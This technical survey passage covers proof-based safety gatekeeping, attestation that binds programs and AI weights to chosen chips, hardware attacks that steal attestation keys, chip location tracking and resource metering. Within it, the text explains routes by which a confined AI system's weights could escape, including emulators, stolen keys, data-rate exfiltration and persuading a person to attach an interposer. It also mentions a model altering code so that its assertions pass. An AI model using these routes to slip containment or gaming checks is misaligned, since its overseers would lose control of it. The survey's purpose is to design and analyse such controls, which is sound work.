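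A checker that has a certificate may not need to run the program at all, as with Necula and Lee's packet filters. Nobody knows whether every program that stays safe for T steps has a short certificate that is quick to check. If both safe and unsafe programs always had one, every problem solvable in exponential time would have short, quickly checkable proofs, and complexity theorists don't know whether that is true.

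### Refusing what arrives without a proof

A gatekeeper does not have to judge every program. Like Necula and Lee's kernel, it can refuse whatever arrives without a valid proof. Pérez-Acle describes what such a gatekeeper can achieve in terms of three sets:

- P, the programs that obey the rule;
- O, the programs in P that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit;
- A, the programs that it does admit.

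The gatekeeper succeeds if it admits every program it must and none that breaks the rule (O ⊆ A ⊆ P). By his admission theorem, a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can do this exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, it is enough for A to be confirmable.

When O equals P, the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, and the earlier impossibility results apply. The task can be trivial when O is modest. For example, a gatekeeper that only has to admit programs that load a number and return it can recognize them from their text. The Linux kernel's checker for eBPF programs, which are small extensions to the kernel, works on the same principle and admits only programs it can prove safe.

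The gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured this on small examples. His sound methods certified as safe 98.2% of all 483,641 programs with one to four instructions. For confidentiality, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose status he could determine. Cruder rules reject a larger share of safe programs as programs grow. A rule that admits only simple machines whose description doesn't contain the forbidden action accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but 47.3% of those with five. In practice, how many safe programs are rejected would depend on how willing programmers are to write code that a prover can handle.

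When a rule forbids an action, an operator can often make a refused program usable by adding a guard that blocks the action. With a guard, the Goldbach program provably never performs the action, whether or not the conjecture is true. If the original program was safe, the guard never intervenes and the outputs are the same. Melo and colleagues propose a similar filter for AI models that are guaranteed to halt, in which a function checks each output and replaces any it rejects with an approved default. Guards take time to run, and blocking an action may leave a task half finished.

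### Does a missing proof mean that there is a flaw?

Tegmark and Omohundro claim that any safety property without a proof can be violated. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem and the fact that even the largest computers have finitely many states.

The completeness theorem for first-order logic, the standard logic for formal proofs, guarantees that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A model here is any structure in which all the axioms are true, not a machine model. A safety property that has no proof is therefore false in at least one model, which Tegmark and Omohundro treat as a way to break the computer.

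But the model in which the property fails may not describe any real computer. If the rulebook of the program q is a proof checker for some set of axioms that includes arithmetic, q searches for a proof of its own safety and misbehaves if it finds one. If the axioms prove nothing false about programs, q is safe and no attacker can make it misbehave, but the axioms cannot prove that it is safe. The completeness theorem still provides a model in which q finds a "proof" and performs the forbidden action. In that model, q finds it only after a number of steps larger than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number, which no physical computer can reach.

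Gumbau Mezquita explains that first-order axioms for the natural numbers always have unintended models like this one. Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that any consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic, and that a machine can list, leaves some true safety properties without a proof.

The claim does hold for one fully described finite machine, because someone could in principle list every state that the machine can reach from any permitted start and input. The list is a proof if no state in it breaks the rule, and otherwise the route to a state that does is a violation. This argument doesn't need the completeness theorem, but it doesn't guarantee a short proof. For the example job without its instruction limit, the list could have about 2^(5.4 × 10⁸) entries.

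Assuming finite hardware does not avoid undecidability when a claim covers machines of every finite size. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no proof system can prove every statement that is true in all finite structures without also proving some that are not. Gumbau Mezquita uses this result to argue against proposals to certify an AI on every possible finite hardware configuration. He accepts that the safety of a single fixed configuration is decidable, although the computation may be infeasible.

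So "this property has no proof" can mean three things. There may be no proof at all, which for a fully described finite machine means that a violation exists. The proof may be too long for anyone to write down, in which case the machine is safe but nobody can show it. Or there may be a short proof that nobody has found yet. Yampolskiy quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky making a similar distinction about the word "impossible", which can mean proved impossible from stated axioms, or only "I can't see any way to do that."

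When a prover fails to find a proof, the operator usually can't tell whether the code has a flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro's policy of refusing to run unproved code is therefore still sensible against a capable adversary. The operator can also search for a violation while the prover searches for a proof, since finding either one settles the question.

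## Can a program be made to run only on chosen machines?

Software alone cannot confine a program to chosen machines, because a program is a string of bits and every copy of the string is the same program. The hardware limit requires host(s) ∈ H at every step, so with H = {A, B} the example job must not run on any other machine C. A programmer could have the job read the machine's serial number and halt unless the number is A's or B's, and a prover could verify that it does. But the proof would assume a machine model in which reading the serial number returns the true one.

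The owner of C can run the job on an emulator, a program that imitates another machine. When the job reads the serial number, the emulator returns A's. If the job times an operation to check whether it is running on real hardware, the emulator also supplies the clock readings. The job's behaviour depends only on its code and inputs, so if the emulator supplies the same inputs as A would, the job runs exactly as it would on A. The owner can also delete the check from the job's code.

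Hiding the check inside scrambled code does not solve the problem. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no method can scramble every program so that its text reveals only what its outputs reveal. Even a perfectly scrambled program would run on C, because the owner can copy it without understanding it.

An emulator fails only if A can do something that the emulator can't, such as compute an answer from a secret key that never leaves A's chip. The operator needs such a secret whenever someone else might obtain the job's files. If the only worry is that the job will send itself to C, a monitor that controls every connection out of A and B is enough.

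### Binding a program to a chip

To bind a program to a chip, engineers encrypt the program and arrange for only the chosen chips to obtain the decryption key. The standard construction has four steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key. It can burn the key into microscopic fuses, or have the chip derive it from a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental variations in manufacture. The manufacturer also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
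2. When the machine starts, code in permanent memory computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the next piece of software before running it. That piece does the same for the one after it. The chip combines the hashes in a running value m, using the rule m ← hash(m, hash(piece)). Software can add to m but cannot set it, so changing any piece changes the final value. Engineers call this measured start-up.
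3. The operator sends the chip a random number r. The chip creates a temporary pair of keys in protected memory and signs a message that contains r, m and the temporary public key. This is the attestation. Because r is new each time, an attacker cannot reuse an old message.
4. The operator checks the certificate and the signature, that m matches the approved software, and that the chip is in A or B. If everything is right, the operator encrypts the program's key, K, with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the software in protected memory can recover K and decrypt the program.

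The same construction works for a neural network's weights. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, offers an attestation service for its data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). According to Nvidia's post introducing the service, software on the host computer collects measurements from the GPU, signed with certificates on the device. A remote service then compares them with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or fail.

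The four steps support a theorem of this form:

for every machine h, if h ever runs the decrypted program, then h ∈ H.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- nobody can extract a chip's private key or read its protected memory;
- nobody can forge a signature, break the encryption or find two inputs with the same hash;
- the manufacturer certifies only genuine chips;
- the approved software never reveals K or the decrypted program;
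- no unencrypted copy exists anywhere else, including on the developers' own computers.

The theorem also covers only this program. Someone who can send many questions to a model on A might use its answers to train an imitation on C. The imitation would have different weights, so the theorem would not apply to it.

For an autonomous system, the assumption about the approved software is hard to meet because it must hold for the system itself. A job that can read its own code can include the code in an output. Engineers can prevent this by making the memory that holds the code executable but not readable. They can't do this for a neural network's weights, which the program must read as data, but they can limit how much the job sends. At one gigabyte a day, a terabyte of weights would take a thousand days to leave the machine. The limit gives small programs little protection, since 64 MiB would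 get out in under two hours.

### What a verified monitor adds

The value m identifies the software the chip loaded, but that software may have a bug. An attacker who exploits the bug after start-up can take the decrypted program without changing m. Several groups have therefore written proofs about the monitor that separates protected programs from the rest of the machine.

In *Komodo*, Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues (2017) describe a monitor of the same name for Arm processors. It runs programs in enclaves, regions of memory that even the operating system cannot read. They first proved that the monitor's machine code matches its specification, then that the specification protects the enclaves.

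Confidentiality cannot be checked on a single trace, as Schneider found, so the proof compares two. Write s ≈ s′ if two states look the same to the operating system, although the secrets inside an enclave may differ. The theorem has the form

if s ≈ s′, then next(s) ≈ next(s′),

where next(s) is the state after the next step. If the operating system cannot see a difference at the start, it never sees one later, except through what the enclave deliberately outputs. A matching theorem for integrity shows that the operating system can affect an enclave only through the enclave's permitted inputs.

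Li, Li and colleagues (2022) proved similar results for a much larger design in *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*. Confidential computing protects a whole virtual machine from the owner of the computer it runs on. In Arm's version, the owner's software still decides how much memory and processor time each protected virtual machine receives, but a small firmware monitor stops that software from reading or changing the virtual machine's contents. The proof covers a prototype of this firmware, including its behaviour when several processors run it at once and reorder their memory accesses.

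The theorem covers confidentiality and integrity but not availability, so the computer's owner can still deny a protected virtual machine processor time. This does not weaken the hardware limit, because denying a program processor time does not let it run on another machine.

Both proofs assume that the hardware keeps protected memory separate, as the machine model describes. Neither covers information that leaks through timing, or a person who attaches equipment to the memory.

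### Physical attacks on the key

In 2025 researchers published three attacks of the second kind on processors from Intel and AMD. All three use an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory.

*Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) used a device built for about $50 to defeat the protections of Intel's SGX, which creates enclaves, and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines. *WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract an attestation key from a server running SGX. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

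*TEE.fail* (2025) extended this to DDR5, the newer type. The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, again spent under $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying they extracted keys from Intel's TDX, which also protects virtual machines, and from SEV-SNP with an extra defence called Ciphertext Hiding. In some cases these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. The weakness is that the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

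The extracted keys also compromise Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs, which relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker with these keys can run AI workloads without the protection that attestation is supposed to guarantee.

An attacker who has an attestation key is in the same position as the emulator's owner. The attacker can use an ordinary computer to sign any value of m, and the operator will then send K to that computer. The proofs about the monitors remain valid but no longer help, because the attacker never has to run one.

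What an attacker can do with one stolen key depends on how the operator wrote H. If H lists individual chips, a key from C is useless, and the attacker has to extract one from A or B. If the operator accepts any genuine chip of a certain model, one key from any such chip is enough. The looser rule is convenient for cloud customers who don't know which machine their program will run on.

These attacks require physical access, so they matter most when A and B are in somebody else's building, and much less when the operator keeps both machines in a guarded room. A program confined to A cannot attach an interposer itself, but it might persuade a person to do so.

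SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations. Both companies regard physical attacks on memory as outside the scope of these protections. This leaves a gap in the hardware limit, because an operator who binds a program to a machine in someone else's possession needs protection from whoever holds that machine.

### One-time programs and quantum copy protection

Cryptographers have studied how much of this protection is possible with simpler hardware or none. In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum described programs that a user can run on only one input. Software alone cannot achieve this, because the user can keep a copy and run it again.

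One solution uses small hardware tokens. For each bit of the input, a token stores two keys, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. When the user chooses a value, the token reveals the key for that value and destroys the other. The program's author encrypts it so that a complete set of keys unlocks the computation for only one input. A program with a 64-bit input would need 64 tokens. The method works for any program with a fixed input size and running time, assuming some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

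The tokens are much simpler than a processor with protected memory, but the secrets inside them must still stay hidden from the person holding them. They limit how often the program runs rather than where, since anyone can carry them to another machine.

Quantum physics offers a different approach, because no physical process can copy an unknown quantum state. *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (Aaronson, 2009) studies programs encoded as quantum states, which the holder can run but cannot turn into two working copies. Such protection is impossible for any function that the holder can learn from its outputs, because the holder can then write a new program for it.

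Ananth and La Placa (2021) considered a weaker goal than full copy protection in *Secure Software Leasing*. The holder returns the quantum state, the issuer checks it, and the holder can then no longer run the program in the standard way. Under common cryptographic assumptions, they proved that some functions cannot have even this protection, and therefore cannot have full copy protection, although nobody can learn them from their outputs. They also constructed a leasing scheme for a restricted class of functions.

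Quantum states do not make one-time programs possible without tokens either. In *Quantum One-Time Programs*, Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila (2013) explain that the holder of a program for an ordinary deterministic function can run it, read the answer and then reverse the computation to recover the original state.

Even perfect quantum copy protection would not keep a program on chosen machines. It would limit the program to one working copy, but the holder could move that copy to another quantum computer.

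### Chips that run only approved programs

The chips could also be made to run only approved programs, whereas the approaches so far restrict the program itself. Tegmark and Omohundro propose this with their provably compliant hardware. They compare its guarantees to laws of physics, arguing that software could no more get around them than a machine could run forever without energy.

The comparison holds for software on a chip that works as its designers modelled it. An interposer is outside that model, so Tegmark and Omohundro's guarantee depends on protection against physical tampering as well as on a proof. They do ask for the specification to include physical security requirements.

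The two methods also need special hardware on different machines. With key release, only A and B need it, because C holds only encrypted data. If the restriction is built into chips instead, every machine outside H that could otherwise run the program needs a chip that blocks it. This won't work for the example job, which needs 64 MiB of memory and would run on almost any laptop. It is more plausible for a large AI model that needs hundreds of specialized chips, since few companies make them. But chips already in use would remain unrestricted until their owners replaced them.

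Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose such a design, called FlexHEG, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It adds two parts to an AI chip. One is a separate processor that monitors the chip and can enforce rules on it, such as a limit on the computation used to train a model. The other is a secure enclosure that protects both the chip and this processor from tampering. The researchers want the whole design to be open source so that rival companies and governments can inspect it.

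The design is "flexible" because people can change the rules after the chips have been sold. Designers therefore don't have to foresee every danger, but whoever controls the updates could use them to disable other people's chips. Tegmark and Omohundro propose addressing this with a "provable meta-contract", a formal rule about who may change the other rules, such as one that requires a vote.

A chip can check something simpler than a full proof, such as an approver's digital signature on the program, which Tegmark and Omohundro allow as one kind of check. This check shows only that the approver signed the program, so confidence that the program is safe depends on how carefully the approver examined it.

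### Checking where a chip is

Some rules concern a chip's location rather than its identity. Geofencing makes a chip work only inside a permitted area, while location verification only reports where the chip is.

A chip cannot be trusted to report its own position, because its owner can feed it false satellite signals. The main alternative measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes how this works. A trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time t and c is the speed of light,

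distance ≤ c · t / 2.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia, and a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply after 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,500 km of the server, so it cannot be on the Chinese mainland, which is about 2,000 km away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer.

Signals take indirect routes through cables, and the chip needs time to compute its answer. Both delay the reply, which loosens the bound on the chip's distance. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That can distinguish most countries but not neighbouring buildings.

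Like attestation, the method assumes that no one can extract the chip's key. A person who did could put the key in a computer beside the landmark server, and that computer could send fast, valid replies while the chip ran in another country.

The equipment seems affordable. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide. The article also quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who thinks Nvidia could add location verification with a firmware update. Transformer reports that researchers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

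But a chip responds only when it is connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It suggests using the delay measurements as a first check, then sending inspectors or requesting a live video tour if something looks wrong.

### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

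Interest in these checks comes mainly from export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 there in 2024 and 2025.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Nvidia said that the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the location check uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications.

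Fleet Intelligence can report a chip in the wrong country but cannot stop it from running, because the part on the customer's computer is, by Nvidia's description, read-only and does not change the machine's configuration. It checks each GPU's integrity daily or on request, but supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, gets only monitoring. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalize companies that ignore it.

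A law could soon make some form of tracking compulsory. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, recalls in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) that Nvidia's representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

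By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland (2026), in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*, reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad.

The mechanism need not be in the chip. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among methods, including on-site inspections and location checks by signal, and gives it up to a year to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal experience, objects that the text specifies only "periodic" inspections. An owner who can predict the date can move chips before the inspectors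 arrive.

The bill also does not require geofencing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that nothing in the bill may be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nvidia had campaigned against kill switches and backdoors in its chips.

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. If licences expired and named a permitted place, the rule could come close to geofencing. It would still restrict only where the chips run, so an operator who wanted to keep a particular program on A and B would also have to encrypt it and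 control who receives the key.

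## How can limits on memory, time and energy be proved?

To keep the example job within 64 MiB of memory and 10⁹ instructions, someone can prove before it starts that no run will exceed those limits, or the operator can meter the job as it runs and stop it when it reaches either limit. Appel and Felten's countdown register is imaginary and belongs to the proof method, but an operator without a proof can build a real one to meter the job.

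A program with a proved bound runs at full speed, and the operator knows beforehand that the budget is large enough. For many programs, though, nobody can find a bound. A meter works on any program, but it slows the program a little and may stop it halfway through a task.

### Ranking functions

Some programming languages accept only programs that end. Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs, normally accepts a function that calls itself only with a proof that the calls end. This rules out infinite loops, but it doesn't provide a useful time limit. A program could start with the number 1, double it once for each element of a 100-element list, and then count down to zero. It would end, but only after about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

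The usual way to prove that a loop ends is to find a ranking function, which assigns a number to each state of the program. The number must be at least zero whenever an iteration starts, and it must fall with every iteration. A whole number cannot do this forever. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give an example that is harder than it looks:

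while x > 0: x ← x − y, then y ← y + 1

While y is negative, x grows. If x starts at 1 and y at −1,000, x climbs to 500,501 before it falls, and the loop ends after 2,002 iterations. Li and colleagues show that no formula of the form ax + by + c meets both requirements. For example, −y falls on every iteration but can become negative while the loop is still running. Their proof needs two phases. In the first, −y falls until y is positive, and in the second, x falls. This shows that the loop ends, but not how many iterations it takes.

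To get a number, the ranking function needs a known starting value. Dall'Olio (2026), in *CrossCheck I*, uses a function that is at least 1 whenever an iteration starts and drops by at least 1 each time. If it starts no higher than K, the loop has at most K iterations. Simple rules then give a bound for the whole program:

- two pieces of code in sequence cost the sum of their costs;
- a conditional costs its test plus the more expensive branch;
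- a loop costs K times its test and body, plus one final test.

Dall'Olio (2026), in *CrossCheck II*, built these rules into a plugin for a C and C++ compiler. If the plugin finds no bound for a function marked as real-time, the function does not compile. For many functions the plugin also writes a certificate, which a separate checker tests using only integer arithmetic. Dall'Olio proved the checker correct in Lean, so users don't have to trust the search that found the bound, but they still have to trust the translation from the C code into the certificate's simpler language. A second check covers part of that translation for most functions.

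The plugin bounded 142 of the 220 loops in 29 benchmark programs, and 131 of those bounds equalled the maximum stated in the benchmark. The checker accepted certificates for 161 of the 165 functions that had a bound. Dall'Olio also generated random functions and ran them 1.23 million times. None of the 863 bounded loops in them exceeded its bound, and 731 reached it.

Other bounds are much too high. For a merge sort of 256 elements, the plugin gives a bound of 3,148,271 cost units because it counts each of the 511 calls as merging the full list. It also often fails to bound loops that depend on a value whose range it doesn't have. In a signal-processing library from the chip designer Arm, it bounded only 161 of 786 functions as they stood, and 616 when Dall'Olio assumed that every unspecified size was between 1 and 1,024.

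AI can help find ranking functions. Li and colleagues ask a language model to write one into the program as extra code, along with assertions that it behaves as required. Other software then checks that the model has not changed the original program, that no required assertion is missing, and that the assertions hold. Without the first check, a model could alter the program to make its assertions true. Using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, this method found valid ranking functions for 333 of 358 C programs known to end, 22 more than PROTON 2.1, the winner of a 2026 competition for such tools.

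The result supports Tegmark and Omohundro's idea of letting AI search for proofs that a simpler program checks. However, each test program had only one loop, and the proofs show only that the loop ends. They also ignore overflow, which happens when a number becomes too large for the machine to store.

Proving that a program gives correct answers does not limit the time, memory or energy it uses. In *Djinnlang* (2026), AI coding agents wrote three programs and their proofs from specifications that people had reviewed. OpenAI's Codex did this in 33 minutes for an estimated $47, whereas Claude Code took 21 hours and cost $1,026. But Codex's programs were three to four hundred times slower, and two of them could not finish their test workloads in a reasonable time. The specification has to include any resource limit the operator wants.

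### Types that pay for memory

In a programming language, a type records what kind of data a value is, such as a list of integers. Amortized resource analysis adds a stock of units to a type, and every step that uses a resource must take units from that stock. *Liquid Resource Types* (2020) credits Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost with introducing the automatic version in 2003, to bound the heap memory that a program requests while it runs. In the notation of *Resource-Guided Program Synthesis* (2019), L¹(int) is a list of integers that carries one unit for every element.

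Suppose a function copies a list, and each element of the copy occupies a new 16-byte cell:

copy(empty list) = empty list

copy(x followed by rest) = new cell containing x, followed by copy(rest)

Let one unit pay for one byte. The input list carries p units per element, and the copy should carry q units per element for later use. When the function takes the first element off the list, it receives p units. It spends 16 on the new cell and places q on it. The remaining elements bring their own units, which pay for copying the rest. So the types are valid if

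p ≥ 16 + q.

If nothing later uses the copy's units, q = 0 and p = 16, so the function needs 16n bytes for n elements. Since 64 MiB is 67,108,864 bytes, the list can have at most 4,194,304 elements. If the program then copies the copy, each element of the first copy must carry 16 units to cover the memory the second needs. This raises p to 32 and lowers the limit to 2,097,152 elements.

A computer can find p and q automatically because the condition is a linear inequality. Grosen (2023) explains in *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with Regular Recursive Types* that the analysis needs only standard type inference and a solver for linear constraints, even when the bound it finds is not linear. Jan Hoffmann and others extended the method to polynomial bounds, such as one proportional to n² for a function that compares every pair among n elements. Their tool, Resource Aware ML, works on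 a subset of the programming language OCaml. The steps the tool takes to assign types to a program also form a proof of the program's resource bound (*Towards Automatic Resource Bound Analysis for OCaml*, 2016).

The 16n bytes cover only the new cells. If the original list also counts towards the 64 MiB, its size must be added. The function also uses the stack, where a program stores data for unfinished calls. Each call to copy waits for the next one to return, so the stack grows with the list and needs its own bound.

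### Certificates for compiled programs

Proof-carrying code can include resource bounds. Crary and Weirich (2000), in *Resource Bound Certification*, designed a type system that can express a limit on a program's running time and check it automatically. The limit can depend on the program's input, and their compiler produces certified executables without human help. A programmer or another analysis has to supply the limit, because the type system only checks it.

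The Mobile Resource Guarantees project applied Hofmann and Jost's method to programs that people download onto small devices. *Resource Guarantees* (Stark, 2006) describes the project's compiler, which uses the resource types to produce both Java bytecode and a proof that the recipient checks. One example program reverses a list by reusing each of its cells, so it needs no new ones.

The recipient must also decide whether a proved bound fits the device. Aspinall and MacKenzie, in *Mobile Resource Guarantees and Policies*, separate the bound that comes with the code from the limit that the device imposes. The copying function comes with a proof that it needs 16n bytes for a list of n elements. The device allows 67,108,864 bytes and accepts lists of at most 4,194,304 elements. The recipient then only has to check the proof and compare the memory needed for the longest list with the device's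 limit.

Carbonneaux, Hoffmann and colleagues (2014), in *End-to-End Verification of Stack-Space Bounds for C Programs*, dealt with the stack. A programmer can't read the size of a call's stack space from C code, because the compiler decides it. They therefore proved bounds on the C code with the sizes left as unknowns, and the compiler filled them in. Suppose main calls f and then g, and f calls h. If M is the space that each function needs, the bound is

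M(main) + max(M(f) + M(h), M(g)).

If the compiler assigns 32, 48, 100 and 16 bytes to the functions main, f, g and h, and the stack is fullest when main calls g, the program needs at most 132 bytes of stack. Carbonneaux and colleagues extended CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of a program, and proved that their version also preserves bounds on stack use. Their version finds these bounds automatically for functions that never call themselves. For recursive functions, a person has to write the proof in a special logic.

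Carbonneaux and colleagues tried the method on benchmark programs and on parts of real systems, including CertiKOS, a verified operating-system kernel. They report that the bounds were close to the stack space the compiled programs used on a Linux machine.

### Why seconds and joules are harder

The number of instructions a program executes depends on its code and input, but the time they take also depends on the state of the processor. Suppose reading a number takes 1 nanosecond if the number is in the cache, a small fast memory, and 100 nanoseconds if the processor has to get it from main memory. Then a billion reads could take anywhere from 1 to 100 seconds.

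Modern processors make running time hard to predict. They predict which instructions come next, start them early, and lose time when the prediction is wrong. Other programs can push data out of a shared cache or delay a read by using the same memory bus. An analyst can assume the worst case for every instruction, but the resulting bound may be many times the real running time. On some processors this bound can even be too low, because a faster step can change the order of later work and make the whole program slower.

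Interrupts add further delay, since the processor leaves the program to deal with a device and then returns. *CrossCheck II* includes a standard formula for this. If the program needs C units of time, and handling an interrupt takes c units at most once every T units, the program finishes within the smallest R for which

C + c · ⌈R / T⌉ ≤ R,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For C = 1,000, c = 50 and T = 200, R is 1,350. Up to seven interrupts can occur in that time, including some that arrive while the program is making up for earlier ones. This formula gives a duration only if one cost unit equals one unit of time. The plugin's standard cost units count operations in the source code, so Dall'Olio leaves deadlines in microseconds to a later check with a timing model of the processor.

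The best-known attempt to prove timing for a whole kernel concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose C code researchers had already proved correct. Kernels that protect programs from each other had been hard to analyse for timing because they were large, had tangled code and depended closely on the hardware. In *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (2011), Blackham, Shi and colleagues analysed seL4's worst-case execution time, the longest the kernel could take.

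A timing analysis has to examine the compiled code, because that is what the processor runs, but compiled code lacks information about loop bounds. Sewell, Kam and Heiser (2017), in *High-assurance timing analysis for a high-assurance real-time OS*, proved facts about seL4's C code and carried them over to the compiled code. Their method found all of seL4's loop bounds automatically and ruled out many paths the program could never take.

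*Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) reports that these bounds were tight, but that the timing tool and hardware data behind them have since become unusable. The seL4 researchers are rebuilding the analysis for 64-bit RISC-V processors. In July 2026, Sillitoe and colleagues were still working on the loop bounds and on reliable figures for how long each instruction takes. A proof that seL4's code is correct does not need these figures, so new hardware timings don't undermine it in the same way.

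Energy depends on even more, including the processor's voltage and temperature and the values it computes with. The simplest bound uses the most power that the hardware can draw:

energy ≤ maximum power × running time.

A machine that never draws more than 300 watts uses at most 600 joules in two seconds. Proving an energy limit this way requires a bound on running time in seconds, which brings all the difficulties described above. An operator can also limit energy physically, for example by powering the machine from a battery that holds no more than the allowed amount.

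### Metering a running program

Ethereum, a network of computers that run the same programs and record the results, charges for every instruction a program runs, in units called gas. An addition uses 3 gas. Whoever starts a program sets a gas limit and pays for the gas it uses. If the program runs out of gas, the network undoes its changes but keeps the payment. WebAssembly, a portable instruction format for browsers and servers, has similar meters. Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, lets an operator give that code a supply of "fuel". Most instructions use one unit, and the code stops with an error when none is left.

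Operating systems measure resources more coarsely. Linux can cap the memory of a group of processes, and if the group needs more, the kernel kills one of them. It can also limit a group to a share of the processor's time, such as 50 milliseconds in every 100, but this doesn't limit the total, so a program could run forever. A separate limit kills a process after a set number of seconds of processor time, though each child process starts its own count.

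seL4 treats processor time as something a program needs permission to use. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* describes a scheduler that lets a program run only if it holds an unforgeable token for processor time. Lyons and Heiser (2016), in *It's Time*, use such controls to protect the deadlines of critical tasks when there is too much work, at the expense of less critical ones.

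Linux's verifier for eBPF extensions is closer to a proof than a meter, because it checks an extension before it runs. The verifier follows the extension's possible paths and rejects it if this takes more than a million instructions, which also limits how long the check takes. An extension that passes needs no instruction counter, but it is not guaranteed to finish quickly. The kernel provides a function that repeats a piece of code up to 8,388,608 times, and the verifier does not step through every repetition. If an extension puts one such loop inside another, the inner code can run about 7 × 10¹³ times.

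Proofs and meters can also work together. Mok and Yu, in *TINMAN*, combine checks on the source code of C programs with checks while the programs run. A meter is especially useful when a proof rests on an assumption about the program. For example, Dall'Olio used a script to add 84 loop bounds from the benchmark's notes, which the plugin accepted without checking. Test runs showed that two were too low by one. A counter in each of those loops could have stopped the program when the loop passed its assumed bound.

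### Proving that the meter works

One proof about a meter covers every program that runs under it. In *Certified Software*, Shao (2010) recommends this approach for operating systems, where programmers can verify a few components that enforce rules on all the others.

Let f be the fuel left and n the number of instructions that the program has executed. At the start, f = C and n = 0. The meter must preserve the invariant

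f ≥ 0 and n + f ≤ C.

Each instruction raises n by one, so before it runs, the meter lowers f by at least one. If f is already zero, the meter stops the program instead. So n never exceeds C, whatever the program does. To save time, many meters lower f once for a whole block of instructions. If the program can enter the block only at its start, the meter can subtract the block's length from f there, and the invariant still holds.

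This short argument depends on several facts about the machine that also need proof:

- the program cannot change f or jump past the code that lowers it;
- f cannot wrap around, since subtracting 1 from zero in a 32-bit register can give 4,294,967,295;
- the meter charges for work that the host does on the program's behalf;
- the stop takes effect before the next instruction.

A meter meant to limit time must also set its prices according to how long each instruction takes. In 2016, attackers slowed Ethereum down with an instruction that cost only 20 gas but made every computer on the network look up data on disk. The meter counted correctly, but the price was far too low, so Ethereum's developers raised it to 700 gas.

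A memory meter can follow the same pattern. It adds the size of each block the program requests and refuses any request that would take the total above M. When the program returns a block, the meter subtracts the same size, so it has to keep its own record of sizes. Otherwise the program could request a small block, report returning a large one, and make the meter subtract memory that is still in use.

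### Neural networks and agents

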